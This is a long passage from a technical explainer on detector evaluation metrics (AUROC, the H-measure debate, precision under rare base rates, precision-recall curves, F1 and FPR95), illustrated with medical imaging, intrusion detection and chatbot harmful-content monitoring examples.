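Banks often rescale the area to 2 × AUROC − 1, which doesn't change the weighting, and call the result the Gini coefficient. It is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect detector. When there are no ties, the Gini coefficient is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly, so Flach's list has a Gini coefficient of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60.

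### What an AUROC leaves out

In the CT example the AUROC is 0.893, but the reader classifies at most 82% of the images correctly at any threshold. Flagging only the "definitely abnormal" images gives a recall of 65% and an FPR of 3%, and flagging the top two ratings gives a recall of 86% and an FPR of 22%. Either way the reader classifies 89 of the 109 images correctly, and every other threshold does worse. Deciding about a single image is harder than ranking a pair, because in a pair one image is known to be normal and the other abnormal.

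The AUROC also can't be used to work out how likely a flagged image is to be abnormal. Of the 35 images rated "definitely abnormal", 33 were abnormal, a precision of 94%. If only one patient in 100 had an abnormality and the reader rated normal and abnormal images as before, precision at this threshold would be about 16%, while the AUROC would still be 0.893. Hanley and McNeil warned that the area describes how well the scores separate the two groups, but doesn't account for the real mix of patients or the consequences of the two kinds of error. They considered this a strength, because it separates the quality of the imaging from decisions about how to use it. That is reasonable when comparing two scanners, but a hospital deciding whom to recall for a second scan needs to consider both the patient mix and the consequences of errors.

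The ROC curve also doesn't measure calibration, so AUROC doesn't either. And because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the threshold someone actually uses.

### Easy negatives

AUROC depends on the test set as well as the detector. If we add 90 negatives to Flach's list, all scoring below the list's lowest score of 0.03, every positive outranks every new negative. This adds 900 correct pairs to the original 80, and the AUROC rises from 0.80 to 980 / 1,000 = 0.98.

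The detector itself has not improved. At a threshold of 0.65 it flags the same seven items as before, six positives and one negative, so its precision is still 86%. The FPR at that threshold has dropped from 10% to 1% only because there are more negatives to divide by. These easy negatives raise the curve without changing precision, unlike the earlier case in which every negative on the list had 100 copies, which greatly reduced precision and left the curve unchanged.

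The pair reading gives a simple rule for mixtures. If a share w of the negatives are easy and the rest are hard, then

AUROC = w × AUROC(easy) + (1 − w) × AUROC(hard),

because a random negative is easy with probability w. Here w is 0.9, and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.98. Someone who builds a test set can therefore get almost any AUROC between the two values by choosing the mix. The same rule holds for easy and hard positives.

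People who test AI detectors often choose whichever negatives are convenient. The cyberattack probe for Gemini flagged innocent security questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary short prompts, so using only ordinary prompts as negatives would make it look better than it is. In an extreme case, if all the harmful prompts in a test were about hacking and all the harmless ones about cooking, a detector that had only learned to recognise computing vocabulary could have an AUROC close to 1. Comparing AUROCs from different papers is therefore risky, even when the detectors are meant to detect the same thing.

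### Hand's objection

The problems so far concern how people use AUROC. In *Measuring classifier performance* (2009), the statistician David Hand argues that the measure itself is flawed, at least for comparing detectors that will make decisions, because it evaluates each detector by a different standard.

The argument starts from the costs of errors. Let c be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a miss plus the cost of a false alarm, so that c = 0.5 if the two are equally bad and c = 0.9 if a miss is nine times as bad. With a base rate of π, the average loss at a given threshold is proportional to

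c × π × (1 − recall) + (1 − c) × (1 − π) × FPR.

For each c, this loss is smallest when the threshold is set at the point where an item's chance of being a positive is 1 − c. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, for example, c is 0.9, and it is worth flagging any item with at least a 10% chance of being a positive.

Often nobody knows c when testing a detector. A reasonable response is to decide how plausible each value of c is, find the smallest loss for each, and take the weighted average. Hand showed that AUROC amounts to an average of this kind, but with peculiar weights. Suppose the weights are such that the best thresholds are spread out exactly as the detector's own scores are, with density π f₊ + (1 − π) f₋. At a best threshold T, c equals the share of items with score T that are negatives, which is (1 − π) f₋(T) divided by that same density. The density cancels, and the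 average loss becomes

π(1 − π) × ∫ [(1 − recall) f₋ + FPR × f₊] dT = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC).

Both parts of the integral are the chance that a random negative outranks a random positive, hence the 2. (This version assumes an ROC curve without dents. For other curves, Hand uses the convex hull.)

So ranking detectors by AUROC is the same as ranking them by average loss, with weights on c that come from each detector's own scores. If most of a detector's scores correspond to a 10% chance of being a positive, the weights concentrate on misses being nine times as bad as false alarms. If the scores are spread around 50%, the weights concentrate on the two errors being about equally bad. Hand considers this absurd, because the harm from missing a cancer depends on the cancer, not on the detector. He gives two ROC curves that both have an AUROC of 0.75, but the implied weights put a probability of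 about 0.7 on the two errors being equally serious for one curve and zero for the other.

### The H-measure

Hand's alternative keeps the average of smallest losses and uses the same weights for every detector. By default the weight on c is 6c(1 − c), a symmetrical hump that is highest at c = 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. The H-measure is then

H = 1 − L / L_max,

where L is the detector's average loss and L_max is the loss of a detector whose curve is the diagonal. H runs from 0 for a useless detector to 1 for a perfect one. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the base rate.

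H and AUROC can disagree about which detector is better. Hand compared two simple models fitted to a small set of bank customers with good and bad outcomes. The first used age, children, other dependents and whether the customer had a phone, and the second used home value, mortgage and regular payments. The first had the lower AUROC (0.567 against 0.591) but the higher H (0.038 against 0.035). Both models are close to useless and the gaps are small, so the example shows that a reversal is possible but not that it often matters.

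Hand admits that the default weights are arbitrary and recommends that anyone who knows something about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm use that knowledge instead. This advice is important for rare targets. A company willing to read 106 conversations to find one harmful one treats a miss as at least 105 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts c at about 0.99. The default weight there is only 4% of the weight at c = 0.5, so H would mostly reflect values of c that don't apply to the company. In their software manual, Anagnostopoulos and Hand recommend a newer default from 2012, which they designed to stay balanced when one class is much rarer than the other.

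### The reply: who chooses the best threshold?

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept Hand's algebra but reject his assumption that once the costs are known, the user always picks the best threshold for them. They think this is too optimistic, because many users have never heard of ROC curves and the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next.

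They propose a cruder user, who picks an item at random from the data and uses its score as the threshold, whatever the costs are. If all values of c are equally likely, the expected loss is

2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) + [π² + (1 − π)²] / 2.

The loss again falls linearly as AUROC rises, but the weights on c are now the same for every detector, which removes the incoherence Hand identified. However, with equal numbers of positives and negatives, even a perfect detector has an expected loss of 0.25, because the user often sets the threshold badly. Flach and colleagues point out that H is close to an older measure, the area under a cost curve, and see no stronger justification for Hand's changes to it.

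*Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) replaces the random threshold with a more realistic choice. The user knows the costs of errors and decides what share of items to flag, flagging more when misses are worse. Expected loss still falls linearly as AUROC rises, and is 1/6 lower than with random thresholds. A user who instead trusts the scores as probabilities and sets the threshold from the costs should compare detectors by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the score and the outcome (1 for a positive, 0 for a negative).

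Their example compares two models on the same data. Model A has the better AUROC (0.79 against 0.67) but the worse Brier score (0.33 against 0.24, where lower is better). The table shows the expected loss when all values of c are equally likely.

| How the user sets the threshold | Loss, model A | Loss, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| From the costs, reading scores as probabilities | 0.328 | 0.231 |
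| By share flagged, with the share set from the costs | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Model A ranks items well but gives them misleading probabilities, so it is the better model only if the user ignores the probabilities and works down the list. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues stress that we can't say which model is better without knowing how the threshold will be set.

Hand returned to the subject with Anagnostopoulos in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...* (2013). They estimate that more than 6,000 papers a year were using AUROC by then. They accept that AUROC is coherent for screening, where staff can examine only a certain share of cases. Whether an item is flagged then depends on how many others score higher, so the probability at the threshold can reasonably differ between detectors. In other settings, they argue, an item with a 91% chance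 of being positive should get the same decision whichever detector produced that probability.

The two sides therefore differ over whether the threshold is a fixed probability, set by how harmful each kind of error is and applied to each item separately, or a position in the ranking. Hand's objection holds only in the first case. Neither side disputes that AUROC is the probability of ranking a random pair correctly, and that meaning is the same for every detector.

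Monitoring a chatbot often resembles screening, because reviewers can read only so many conversations a day. Hand and Anagnostopoulos also object that, even for screening, AUROC treats every share of cases the operator might want to examine, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. A team that can read 1,000 conversations out of a million will flag 0.1% of them, and perhaps 0.2% after hiring. It has little use for an average over all shares up to 100%, and if it knows its share in advance, it can measure recall at that share.

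## Precision, the base rate and precision-recall curves

A detector's precision is the probability that a flagged conversation is harmful, which is what someone opening that conversation wants to know. Precision can be calculated at every point on an ROC curve if the base rate is known. The curve alone is not enough, because it is the same whatever the base rate.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

As before, π is the base rate. Out of all items, a share π × TPR are positives that the detector flags, and a share (1 − π) × FPR are negatives that it flags. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

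precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

This is Bayes' rule. It is easier to use in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR.

The left side is the odds that a flagged item is a positive, and π / (1 − π) is the odds for an item picked at random. A flag therefore multiplies the odds by TPR/FPR. On an ROC plot, this ratio is the slope of the line from the bottom left corner to the operating point.

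In the example of a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, the odds that a conversation is harmful start at 1 to 9,999. With a recall of 95% and an FPR of 1%, a flag multiplies those odds by 95, which gives the same 0.9% precision as the counts did. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% raises precision to 8.7%, and cutting it to 0.01% raises precision to 48.7%. Improving recall raises precision far less. At an FPR of 1%, even perfect recall would only bring precision from 0.94% to 0.99%.

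The table keeps recall at 95% and varies the base rate as well.

| Base rate | Precision at 1% FPR | Precision at 0.1% FPR | Precision at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49.0% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 48.7% | 90.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.7% | 48.7% |

When targets are rare, a tenfold drop in the base rate lowers precision almost exactly as much as a tenfold rise in the FPR. In the first column, the same detector's precision falls from about 99% to about 1%.

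A flag with a precision of 0.9% is still strong evidence, because it makes harm about 95 times as likely, though from a very low starting probability. A second detector with the same rates and independent errors would multiply the odds by 95 again and bring precision to 47%. This is the appeal of systems like Anthropic's, where a probe that uses little compute passes the items it flags to a stronger classifier. But two detectors often make the same mistakes, so the second one's rates need to be measured on items that the first has flagged.

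### Axelsson and the base-rate fallacy

People tend to ignore the base rate when they estimate such probabilities, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic statement of the problem for software that watches a computer network for break-ins.

Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users and one security officer. The computers write 1,000,000 log records a day, which he grouped into 100,000 events of ten records each. Two of these events are intrusions, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. With perfect recall and an FPR of 1 in 100,000, the officer gets two real alarms and one false alarm a day, a precision of about two-thirds. Lowering recall to 70% only reduces precision to 58%. But if the FPR rises to 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and precision is about 2%, even with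 perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions.

Axelsson argued that low precision would teach the officer to ignore alarms even when there was time to check them all, as there would be with three a day and perhaps even with 102. He had no experiments from computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

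He then compared published test results with a target of 70% recall at an FPR of 1 in 100,000. Several systems had FPRs between ten and a thousand times too high, especially those that flag any unusual behaviour. Some systems that look for the signatures of known attacks came close to the target, although he doubted that the tests showed how well they would work in practice.

The exact target depends on the assumed site and its two daily intrusions, and on the unit of counting. An FPR of 1 in 100,000 means one false alarm a day if the detector judges events, but ten if it judges records. Similarly, a chatbot company that counts messages will get a different base rate and FPR from one that counts conversations.

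### Precision on a balanced test set

Test sets often contain equal numbers of positives and negatives. The base rate is then 50%, and the formula for precision reduces to TPR / (TPR + FPR). For the detector with 95% recall and a 1% FPR, this gives the 99% in the top row of the table. That figure would be a badly misleading forecast of the detector's precision on a chatbot where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful.

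The odds form corrects this. On a balanced test set, the odds of precision are TPR/FPR, and multiplying them by the base-rate odds in real use gives the odds of precision to expect there. If the test set isn't balanced, its odds of precision must first be divided by its own base-rate odds. For example, the Gemini cyberattack probe caught 91.4% of short, plainly worded attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. Its precision would be 99.2% on equal numbers of the two, but 1.3% if one prompt in 10,000 were an attack.

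*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends building the test set to measure TPR and FPR accurately, then calculating precision from them at each base rate of interest. This is usually more practical than matching the real base rate, which would take 10,000 conversations for each harmful one. The calculation corrects for the number of negatives but not for how easy they are to classify.

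Small errors in the measured FPR also matter much more for rare targets. Suppose recall is 95% and the measured FPR is 0.1%, but the true FPR is 0.3%. The true precision is then 99.7% instead of the estimated 99.9% on a balanced set, but 3.1% instead of 8.7% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

### The precision-recall curve

A precision-recall curve plots precision on the vertical axis against recall on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. A perfect detector reaches the top right corner. Random flagging gives a horizontal line at the height of the base rate, because a random selection contains the same share of positives as the whole set. The precision of random flagging is therefore 50% on a balanced test set and 0.01% in the chatbot example.

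The area under the precision-recall curve is called AUPRC. The usual estimate is average precision, which is the mean of the precisions calculated with the threshold at each positive's score in turn. In Flach's list of ten positives and ten negatives, the four highest scores belong to positives, so precision is 100% at each of them. The fifth positive comes after one negative, so precision falls to 5/6, or 83%. The sixth follows directly, and precision rises to 6/7, or 86%. A precision-recall curve can zigzag like this, whereas an ROC curve never falls. Over all ten positives, the average precision is 0.84.

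The next table shows what happens when the same list gets more negatives, in the two ways that came up earlier.

| Test set | Base rate | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 50% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 100 copies of each negative | 1% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 90 very easy negatives added | 9% | 0.98 | 0.84 |

Average precision responds in the opposite way from AUROC. Copying the negatives halves it, but adding the easy negatives doesn't change it, because they never lower the precision measured at a positive's score.

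In a small sample, the expected AUPRC of a random ranking is slightly above the base rate. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) gives an expected average precision of 0.512 for 100 positives and 100 negatives, where the base rate is 0.5. The worst possible AUPRC is also above zero. In a balanced set, a detector that ranks every negative above every positive still has 50% precision once it flags everything, and its AUPRC is about 0.31. At a base rate of 1%, the same detector's AUPRC is 0.005. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space* (2012) calculates how much of the plot no detector can reach.

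Joining distant points on a precision-recall curve with straight lines is also a mistake. Choosing randomly between two thresholds gives average counts of true and false positives that lie on a straight line between the counts at each threshold. Precision is a ratio of these counts, so it generally doesn't change linearly with recall. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) gives an extreme example with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, where the detector's one useful operating point has 2% recall and perfect precision. Straight lines give an area under the curve of 0.50, when the correct area is 0.031.

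### The F1 score

The F1 score describes a single threshold. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the smaller of the two. For the chatbot detector with 95% recall and 0.9% precision, F1 is 0.019, while the ordinary average is 0.48. Like precision and recall, F1 does not depend on the number of true negatives.

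F1 treats false positives and misses as only roughly equally bad, even though they have the same weight in the formula. The denominator equals the number of flagged items plus the number of positives. Flagging one more item adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the item is a positive. On average, this raises F1 if the item's chance of being a positive is more than half the current F1.

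If a detector's best F1 is 0.8, the best threshold is therefore a 40% chance of being positive, which treats a miss as 1.5 times as bad as a false positive. If its best F1 is 0.1, the threshold is 5%, and a miss is treated as 19 times as bad. The implied costs depend on the detector, which is what Hand objected to in AUROC. The variant Fβ lets the user weight each miss β² times as heavily as a false positive, so F2 counts a miss as four false positives, but its implied costs also shift with the score.

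Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, assessed 32 measures by two criteria. The first was whether a model with the correct probabilities gets the best expected score. The second was whether the measure either assesses only statistical quality or properly accounts for the costs of errors. Only F1 failed both. Their main example is a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend more extensive surgery when that chance is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Maximizing F1 would give the same threshold only if the model's best F1 were 0.2.

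They recommend net benefit instead, where the user states how many false alarms are acceptable per catch. If a company accepts up to nine false alarms per harmful conversation caught, each false alarm subtracts a ninth of a catch. At an FPR of 1%, the chatbot detector's net benefit is 95 − 9,999/9, or about −1,016, so the company would do better to flag nothing. At an FPR of 0.01%, the net benefit is about 84.

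### The case for precision-recall plots

Davis and Goadrich showed that, on a given dataset, one detector's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere if and only if its precision-recall curve is too. At any given recall, both detectors have the same number of true positives, so the one with fewer false positives has both the lower FPR and the higher precision. Many researchers believe that AUPRC is a better measure than AUROC when positives are rare, and they often cite this paper, but its main result is about curves and shows how closely the two plots agree.

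When the ROC curves of two rankings cross, the ranking with the higher AUROC can have the lower AUPRC. Davis and Goadrich constructed two rankings of 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. The first puts over half of the positives near the top, and has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514. The second has a higher AUROC, 0.875, but an AUPRC of 0.038. They also remarked that ROC curves can overstate performance when positives are rare, because a large increase in false positives may barely change the FPR.

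Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) turned that remark into a recommendation in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. In one of their simulations, a detector reaches 50% recall at an FPR of 16%. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, that means 500 true positives and 160 false positives. With 10,000 negatives, the false positives rise to 1,600 and most flags are wrong, but the point on the ROC plot stays in the same place. They also simulated two detectors with an AUROC of 0.8, although one was much better at ranking positives at the very top.

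Their real example was software that searches a genome for the genes of microRNAs, short molecules that help regulate other genes. They ran five such programs on 111 positives and 13,444 negatives from a worm.

| Program | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| RNAmicro | 0.886 | 0.054 |
| MiRFinder | 0.772 | 0.106 |
| ProMiR | 0.711 | 0.035 |
| miPred | 0.707 | 0.024 |
| RNAfold | 0.706 | 0.015 |
| Chance | 0.5 | 0.008 |

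RNAmicro clearly has the best AUROC, at 0.886, but MiRFinder is better at the top of the list, where it can find about a quarter of the genes with a quarter of its flags correct. A biologist with money to test a few dozen candidates should probably choose MiRFinder, but could not tell this from the AUROCs.

### The case against switching to AUPRC

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that the ROC curve is sound in such cases. They simulated three detectors of different quality with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives. The AUROCs stayed the same and ranked the detectors correctly, while the AUPRCs changed drastically. In their view, the ROC curve describes the detector itself, while the precision-recall curve also depends on the dataset. Comparing AUPRCs across datasets with different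 base rates is therefore a mistake. They found that subtracting the chance level, or dividing by it, doesn't fix this, because the effect of the base rate depends on the shape of the curve.

They agree that the full AUROC can miss differences at the top of the list, but they attribute this to averaging over the whole curve, not to the rarity of positives. They propose using the partial area up to an FPR of 10%, which separates Saito and Rehmsmeier's two simulated detectors and doesn't depend on the base rate. They tested it on programs that predict which parts of an antibody bind to its target. The better program led by only 0.02 on AUROC but by 0.07 on the partial area.

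An FPR limit of 10% is much too loose for very rare targets. Richardson and colleagues imagine a researcher who can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies. An FPR of 10% would produce about 10,000 false positives, so nearly all of the partial area comes from thresholds this researcher could never use.

The most detailed analysis of the difference is by McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They write both areas as averages over thresholds t set at the scores of random positives:

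AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / share of items flagged at t].

The only difference that depends on the detector is the division by the share of examples it flags. This share is small at high thresholds, so false positives near the top of the list reduce AUPRC the most. In Flach's list, swapping the negative at 0.79 with the positive just below it raises AUROC by 0.01, as does swapping the negative at 0.24 with the positive below it. The first swap raises average precision by 0.017, but the second raises it by only 0.004. Positives and negatives are equally common in this list, so the rarity of positives doesn't explain the extra weight at the top.

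McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUPRC and AUROC should depend on which mistakes matter. They suggest AUPRC when false positives are expensive, as in choosing molecules for laboratory tests. They prefer AUROC when nobody knows yet how people will use the detector. They also prefer it when misses are very harmful, as in cancer screening, because the threshold will then be low.

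They also argue that AUPRC can be unfair when a dataset contains groups with different base rates, because the group with more positives tends to fill the top of the ranking. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, repeatedly choosing the change that most improved AUPRC helped the 5% group far more, and in one version it made the ranking within the 1% group worse. On four real datasets, the evidence was mixed when the groups had similar base rates, but the effect grew as the difference in base rates increased. A detector that covers both a common and a rare kind of misuse could have the same problem.

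The belief that AUPRC is better for rare targets seems to have spread partly through careless citation. McDermott and colleagues used a language model to search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing, and 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most commonly cited source was Davis and Goadrich, who recommend looking at precision-recall curves but never claim that the area under them is the better summary.

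### Where the dispute stands

The critics are right that rarity doesn't distort AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues also see no grounds for calling it misleading, and they criticise AUPRC for having no clear interpretation. But rarity affects which part of the ranking matters. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, an FPR of 10% means about 1,000 false alarms for every positive in the data. Few teams could handle that many, even if they considered a miss very serious, yet 90% of the weight in AUROC goes to FPRs above 10%. McDermott and colleagues' advice to use AUROC when misses are serious therefore suits moderately rare targets better than extremely rare ones.

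In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue that AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve both suit screening when it is not yet known how many items the staff will examine. For decisions made one at a time, they recommend measures like the Brier score instead. Screening is also the case in which Hand and Anagnostopoulos accepted AUROC.

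Practice in 2026 is still divided. *VAE-Inf* (2026) repeats the older view that AUROC can mislead when positives are rare, citing Saito and Rehmsmeier. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which covers a competition to detect early cancer in the oesophagus, agrees with McDermott and colleagues and adds that neither AUROC nor the area under the precision-recall curve shows how many false alarms doctors would face. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), on a rare heart condition, uses average precision to choose between models because screening starts with the highest-ranked cases. It also reports AUROC and warns against comparing average precision across datasets.

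*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both areas because its users need to limit the share of flags that are false. It instead measures how much recall a detector can achieve within such a limit. If the chatbot company required at least half of all flags to be correct, it could allow at most 95 false positives at 95% recall, or an FPR of just under 0.01%.

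## The false positive rate at 95% recall

AUROC and AUPRC both average over many thresholds. FPR95 describes only one, the threshold τ₉₅ at which recall is 95%, and gives the share of negatives that the detector flags there:

FPR95 = FPR(τ₉₅), where TPR(τ₉₅) = 95%.

On an ROC plot, the FPR95 is the value on the horizontal axis where the curve reaches 95% on the vertical axis. Lower values are better, and a perfect detector has an FPR95 of 0%. Random flagging gives 95%, because it has to flag 95% of all items to catch 95% of the positives. Even an FPR95 of 70% is therefore clearly better than chance.

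Like the rest of the ROC curve, FPR95 doesn't depend on the base rate. The detector in the million-conversation example has an FPR95 of 1%, which would be excellent on most benchmarks, yet 99% of its flags are wrong.

### When no threshold gives exactly 95%

Flach's list has ten positives and ten negatives. Each positive adds 10 percentage points of recall, so recall jumps from 90% to 100%, skipping 95%. It first reaches 90% at an FPR of 50%, and 100% at an FPR of 70%. Researchers handle such gaps in two ways.

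*D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a method for detecting false answers by language models, uses the threshold whose recall is closest to 95%. In Flach's list, 90% and 100% are equally close, so FPR95 could be 50% or 70%. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026), which looks for errors in a model's step-by-step reasoning, uses the threshold with the lowest recall that is at least 95%. For Flach's list, this gives an FPR95 of 70%.

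The difference can be much larger when many items have the same score. With the five-point ratings in Hanley and McNeil's CT example, flagging everything above "definitely normal" gives a recall of 94.1% and an FPR of 43%, and the only lower threshold flags every image. FPR95 is therefore 43% by the "closest" rule and 100% by the "at least" rule. Choosing between the two thresholds at random, with suitable probabilities, would give a recall of exactly 95% at an FPR of 52%.

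Two results from Zhao and colleagues show the same effect. Their dummy classifier, which ignores its input, had an FPR95 of 100% on all three datasets instead of the 95% expected by chance. Such a classifier gives so few different scores that it can reach the required recall only by flagging everything. On one dataset, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) had by far the highest AUPRC of the classifiers they compared, but its FPR95 was also 100%. It must have scored more than 5% of the wrong steps as low as the least suspicious correct step. That dataset's test set had only about 50 wrong steps, so three scored that low would have been enough.

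Like AUROC, FPR95 is sensitive to easy negatives. Adding the 90 easy negatives to Flach's list raised its AUROC to 0.98 and cut its FPR95 from 70% to 7%.

### From matching photographs to spotting unfamiliar images

An early use of the measure was in computer vision. In *Learning Local Image Descriptors* (2007), Winder and Brown studied how a program can recognise the same physical point in two photographs, for example to build a 3D model of a building from tourists' pictures. The program turns the small image patch around each point into a list of numbers, called a descriptor, and treats two patches as a match if their descriptors are close.

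Winder and Brown tested many descriptor designs on 50,000 matching and 50,000 non-matching pairs of patches from photographs of Notre Dame. They tuned each design to maximise the area under the ROC curve, which they considered a robust, general-purpose measure. But they reported the test results as the percentage of false matches when a design detects 95% of the correct ones. For one design, arranging the regions it summarised in rings instead of a square grid cut this figure from 6.5% to 3.9%. The best designs made a third as many false matches as SIFT, the standard descriptor at the time.

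A lower FPR95 on such pairs may not mean better matching in practice. If a program compares a patch with 1,000 wrong patches from another photograph, an FPR of 3.9% gives about 39 false matches along with the correct one. Many programs therefore also check whether the closest patch is much closer than the second closest. Success then depends on whether the correct patch is closer than all the others, which a test on isolated pairs doesn't measure directly. Winder and Brown left this check out for simplicity, noting that an earlier comparison had found it made little difference to the ranking of descriptors.

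Ten years later, FPR95 was the headline number in a paper on out-of-distribution detection, the task of telling inputs unlike a model's training data from inputs like it. An image classifier that has learned ten kinds of object will put any picture into one of the ten, even a picture of something else, and often with high confidence. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, proposed a detector called ODIN for such pictures. An existing method used the classifier's highest class probability as the score, on the theory that the classifier is less sure about unfamiliar images. ODIN makes two changes to this:

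1. It divides the classifier's raw outputs by a constant T, often as large as 1,000, before converting them to probabilities.
2. It changes every pixel very slightly in the direction that raises the highest probability, and then computes the score again. This tends to raise the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones.

For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and tested against pictures from a broader collection, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% and raised AUROC from 0.953 to 0.991. The AUROC improvement looks much smaller partly because of how AUROC is expressed. The share of wrongly ranked pairs, which is one minus AUROC, fell by a factor of five, from 4.7% to 0.9%.

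Liang and colleagues chose T and the size of the pixel change to minimise FPR95 on 1,000 images from the same unfamiliar collection they then tested on. Someone who deploys a detector doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like, so this tuning could have made the results better than they would be in use. But Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning images seemed to matter little.

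### Two opposite conventions

Liang and colleagues counted the familiar images as positives. A false positive is therefore an unfamiliar image that the detector accepts as familiar, and the 4.3% is the share of unfamiliar images it accepts when it rejects 5% of familiar ones. Most other kinds of detection count the thing being looked for as the positive. Under that convention the unfamiliar images are the positives, and the same 4.3% is the miss rate at an FPR of 5%.

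DeVries and Taylor (2018) followed ODIN's convention in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, as did *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a paper on arc welding. Ding and colleagues appear to do the same, since their score is higher for answers more likely to be correct.

Zhao and colleagues count reasoning errors as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of correct steps that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the errors. In *What Information Matters?*, Wang, Qiu and Huang (2026) work on networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other, and count the unfamiliar items as the positives.

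| | Normal items are positives | Anomalies are positives |
|---|---|---|
| What the threshold fixes | The detector rejects 5% of normal items | The detector misses 5% of anomalies |
| What FPR95 measures | Share of anomalies missed | Share of normal items flagged |
| Examples | Liang and colleagues; DeVries and Taylor | Zhao and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |

Switching conventions can change FPR95 a great deal but leaves AUROC the same, because swapping the names of the classes doesn't affect whether the detector ranks a pair correctly. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that researchers use both conventions, sometimes without saying which. They point out that a well-known benchmark and a well-known method use "FPR@95" to mean different things.

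This also complicates any argument about whether to fix recall or the FPR, because much of the work that made FPR95 popular fixes the false alarm rate at 5% and reports what fraction of anomalies the detector misses.

### What AUROC says about FPR95

If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC determines FPR95. Let the negatives have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the positives mean d and standard deviation 1. Write Φ(x) for the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. The difference between a random positive and a random negative has mean d and standard deviation √2, so

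AUROC = Φ(d / √2).

To catch 95% of the positives, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations below their mean, at d − 1.645. The share of negatives above it is

FPR95 = Φ(1.645 − d).

Solving the first equation for d and putting the result into the second gives these values:

| AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95% |
| 0.80 | 68% |
| 0.90 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 5% |
| 0.999 | 0.3% |

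An AUROC of 0.90, which many papers would call excellent, corresponds to flagging more than 40% of the negatives at 95% recall. The conversion works well for some real detectors. It predicts an FPR95 of 4.5% from ODIN's AUROC of 0.991, close to the measured 4.3%. But it substantially underestimates the rate for the older method, predicting 23% from an AUROC of 0.953 when the measured value was 34.7%.

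The conversion fails when the two classes have different spreads. Suppose detectors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.95, and both give the negatives scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The positives have a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and 2 for B. If σ is this standard deviation, the formulas become

AUROC = Φ(d / √(1 + σ²)) and FPR95 = Φ(1.645σ − d).

The mean score of the positives has to be 1.84 for A and 3.68 for B to give the same AUROC.

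| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| FPR95 | 15% | 35% |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 16% | 75% |
| FPR95 with the classes swapped | 35% | 15% |

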